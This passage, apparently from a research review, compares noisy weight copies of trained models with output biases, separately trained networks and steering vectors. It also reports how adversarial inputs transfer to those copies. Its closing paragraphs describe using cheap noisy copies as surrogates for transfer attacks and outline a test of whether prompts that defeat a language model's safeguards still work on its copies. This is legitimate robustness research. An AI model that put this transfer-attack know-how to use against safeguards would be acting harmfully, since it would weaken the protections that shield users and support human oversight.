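In the "sampling and vote" column, the unaltered template alone answers each question 50 times, choosing its tokens partly at random, and the most common answer becomes the final one. This method reached 92.1% on Countdown. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for this kind of vote on the same model, which made the noisy copies look much better by comparison.

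The noisy copies give different answers. Voting among them raises the score by 25 points, which could not happen if they all failed on the same questions. But repeated attempts by a single strong model produce a similar gain, so the gain is not evidence that noise adds variety beyond what the template already has.

### Are the selected copies specialists?

Selecting the best copies matters more in weaker models. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 24.9% with sampling and voting, 33.2% with weight noise and 40.4% with output bias. Random sampling starts afresh each time, so there are no fixed copies to select from. An altered copy stays the same from one question to the next, so one that did well on the 200 examples may also do well on new ones.

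The selected solutions can be quite crude. The chemistry task is to classify a reaction as one of ten types, and always naming the most common type scores 31.9%. In the matched comparison, both methods ended at exactly 31.9% on all three Qwen models.

Dufour and colleagues also tested the selected OLMo copies on new Countdown questions. The best copy beat the template by 11 points on the selection examples but by only 2.4 points on the new ones. In a related test on 200 new questions, selected copies averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen copies 69.4% and the template 67.7%. Most of the apparent specialization in this case was therefore luck on the selection examples.

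Averaging the weights of the selected copies produced a network that was at most 3.3 points better than the template and did worse on two mathematics tasks. This is only weak evidence against hidden specialists, because averaging removes most of what made the copies different. A plain average of 50 unrelated noise vectors is about a seventh as long as each of them.

### Small weight changes as output shifts

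Dufour and colleagues explain the similar results with a first-order approximation. If ℓ(x) is the list of token scores for a text x, then for noise ε

ℓ(x) after noise ≈ ℓ(x) + J(x)ε

where J(x) records how fast each score changes with each weight. To test the approximation, they looked at the places in a text where noise changed the top-scoring token, and counted how often the formula predicted the same new token:

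| σ | Changes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

At σ = 0.001, weight noise therefore acts mostly as a shift in the output scores, which an output bias produces directly. But J(x) depends on the text, so weight noise shifts the scores differently for each input, while the bias is the same for all of them. Two thirds of the noisy copies in Gan and Isola's method also had σ = 0.002 or 0.003, where the approximation is worse. The test used fixed texts, and Dufour and colleagues note that small discrepancies can grow as a model writes a long answer.

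The researchers concede that the gains are real and that the weights near a trained model may still have useful structure. Their language experiments used models with at most 7 billion weights, and larger models may show effects that an output bias does not reproduce.

### When a random search finds better copies

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer a possible explanation for why random noise sometimes improves a model. They adapted 18 language models to 17 tasks by learning one vector per layer and adding it to the model's internal state for every input. This raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on weights, reached 74.5%. They conclude that the models already had most of the ability they needed, and that adding the same vectors to every input was enough to bring it out.

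The vector used to push a model towards a behaviour doesn't have to be exact. Researchers stretched, shrank and rotated the learned vectors for nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or repeating the last word of the prompt. Half the gain typically remained at lengths from 0.61 to 1.86 times the original, or after a rotation of up to 50 degrees. If random noise works by happening to push the model into the region that produces a behaviour, it should succeed more often when that region is wide.

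To test this, Gröger and colleagues made 300 noisy copies of each model, kept the 20 that did best and tested them on new examples. On GSM8K, some copies still beat the template in 12 of the 18 models. On the nine behaviours, the search succeeded in 17% of the cases in the widest quarter of regions and in none of those in the narrowest quarter. It never succeeded for the three behaviours with the narrowest regions. Width correlated moderately with success (0.43), though they measured width in the model's internal states, not in its weights.

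In this account, as with Dufour and colleagues' output bias, noise brings out abilities the template already has. If that is right, noisy copies will differ in which abilities they use most readily but will probably share the template's deeper limitations.

### Noise compared with separate training

Networks trained separately differ from each other much more than noisy copies of one trained network do. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained image classifiers several times from different random starting weights. They also made altered copies of single trained networks, for example by moving the weights in random directions or drawing each weight from a Gaussian fitted to its recent values in training. They measured how often two networks gave different answers.

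Any copy that loses accuracy must disagree with its template on some images, so disagreement has to be judged relative to the copy's accuracy. Fort and colleagues derived two reference values for this comparison. Suppose a template gets 90% of images right in a ten-category task and a copy gets 88%. They would disagree on about 2% of images if the copy behaved like the template with a few answers changed at random, and on about 21% if their errors were independent.

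The separately trained networks had a better combination of accuracy and disagreement than any of the altered copies, but even they disagreed less than they would have if their errors were independent. Their advantage grew with harder tasks and stronger networks, which suggests that adding noise may be a poor way to get varied copies of a large model.

Fort and colleagues also gave classifiers trained on animals and vehicles photographs of house numbers, which they had never seen. They compared the predicted probabilities of five networks made by each method, using a divergence that is zero when all five agree:

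| How the networks were made | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Separate training | 0.384 |
| Random directions from one network | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints from one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian along the five main directions of recent training | 0.087 |
| Separate Gaussian for each weight | 0.034 |

Adding independent Gaussian noise to each weight, the closest match to the noise in the language model experiments, produced about a tenth as much variety as training networks separately. How much each weight had recently moved determined the amount of noise it received. More noise could make the copies differ more, but it would reduce their accuracy.

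Fort and colleagues found a curved path of networks between two separately trained ones. Along it, accuracy stayed fairly constant while the predictions changed substantially. Finding that path took a second trained network and further optimization, so adding random noise to a network is unlikely to move it along such a path.

### Inputs that fool both the template and its copies

The most direct test of shared weaknesses is to build inputs that fool the template and give them to its copies. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018) did this with small image classifiers in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*. They added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 to the weights, which lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images only slightly, from 84.0% to 83.3%.

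Their attack looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the template choose a particular wrong category. A strength setting determines how far the wrong category's score must lead. At strength 0 the image only just fools the template. The table shows accuracy on the doctored CIFAR-10 images:

| Attack strength | Size of the change to the image | Template | Noisy copy | Separately trained network |
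|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0% | 69.7% | 81.6% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0% | 8.9% | 78.9% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0% | 0.2% | 72.9% |
| 20 | 1.15 | 0.1% | 7.1% | 58.9% |

Noise protected the copy well against the weakest attack, but an attacker who changed the image about 50% more could fool the noisy copy almost every time. A separately trained network lost only a few more points against this stronger attack. The last column slightly understates the benefit of separate training, because Zhou and colleagues picked the network at random from a pool of ten that included the attacked one.

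The contrast was even sharper on handwritten digits, where the noisy copy's accuracy fell from 66.3% to zero when the strength rose from 0 to 5, while the separately trained networks still scored 92.4%.

The margin between the top two scores explains this pattern. An image that barely fools the template gives the right and wrong categories nearly equal scores, so a small random change can restore the right answer. Once the wrong category has a clear lead, the same noise is too weak to reverse it. Answer flips are also most common when the scores are nearly tied, so a high flip rate is weak evidence of whether two networks share the errors they make by a wide margin.

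Noisy copies did better against a different attack, which limited the largest change to any pixel and took a fixed number of steps. At the attack's strongest setting, the template classified 15.8% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 58.6% for noisy copies and 58.1% for separately trained networks. This attack did not require the wrong category to lead by a set amount, so many of its images may have been close to ties between categories.

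Some of the results for groups of networks are puzzling. At strength 5, a vote among ten noisy copies was right on 50.4% of CIFAR-10 images, which is hardly possible if each copy is right on only 8.9%. The exact figures may therefore be unreliable, but the large gap between noisy and separately trained networks appeared in both datasets.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the amount of noise in groups of ten separately trained networks that voted on each image. More noise gave better protection against strong attacks but lowered accuracy on ordinary and weakly doctored images. In these experiments, noise that preserved accuracy on ordinary images mainly corrected borderline errors.

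### Retraining after the noise

*Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) describes a way to protect cars that leave the factory with identical image classifiers. Each car adds random noise to the factory network's weights, then retrains the network while the car's computer is idle. Starting from the noisy weights made retraining up to four times as fast as training from scratch.

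Doctored images designed to fool the original network still fooled new networks 7% to 17% of the time. But a fooled network's wrong answer was hard to predict, so several networks in one car tended to give different answers for the same doctored image. The system treats those differences as a warning of a possible attack and can prompt the driver to decide.

Models trained separately can still share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found this even between models from different companies. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that files built to fool one malware detector also fooled another version trained with different randomness. Attackers who trained several detectors of their own and fooled all of them at once did almost as well as by attacking the target directly. An attacker with the template could use noisy copies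 in the same way with much less computation, because making another copy requires no training.

Researchers do not seem to have published an equivalent test for language models, which would mean collecting prompts that defeat a template's safeguards and counting how many still work on its copies as σ grows. The nearest results cover refusals in general. Chen and colleagues' mildly noisy copies all refused, while Badkur and Dak's varied greatly but had already lost much of their mathematical skill.
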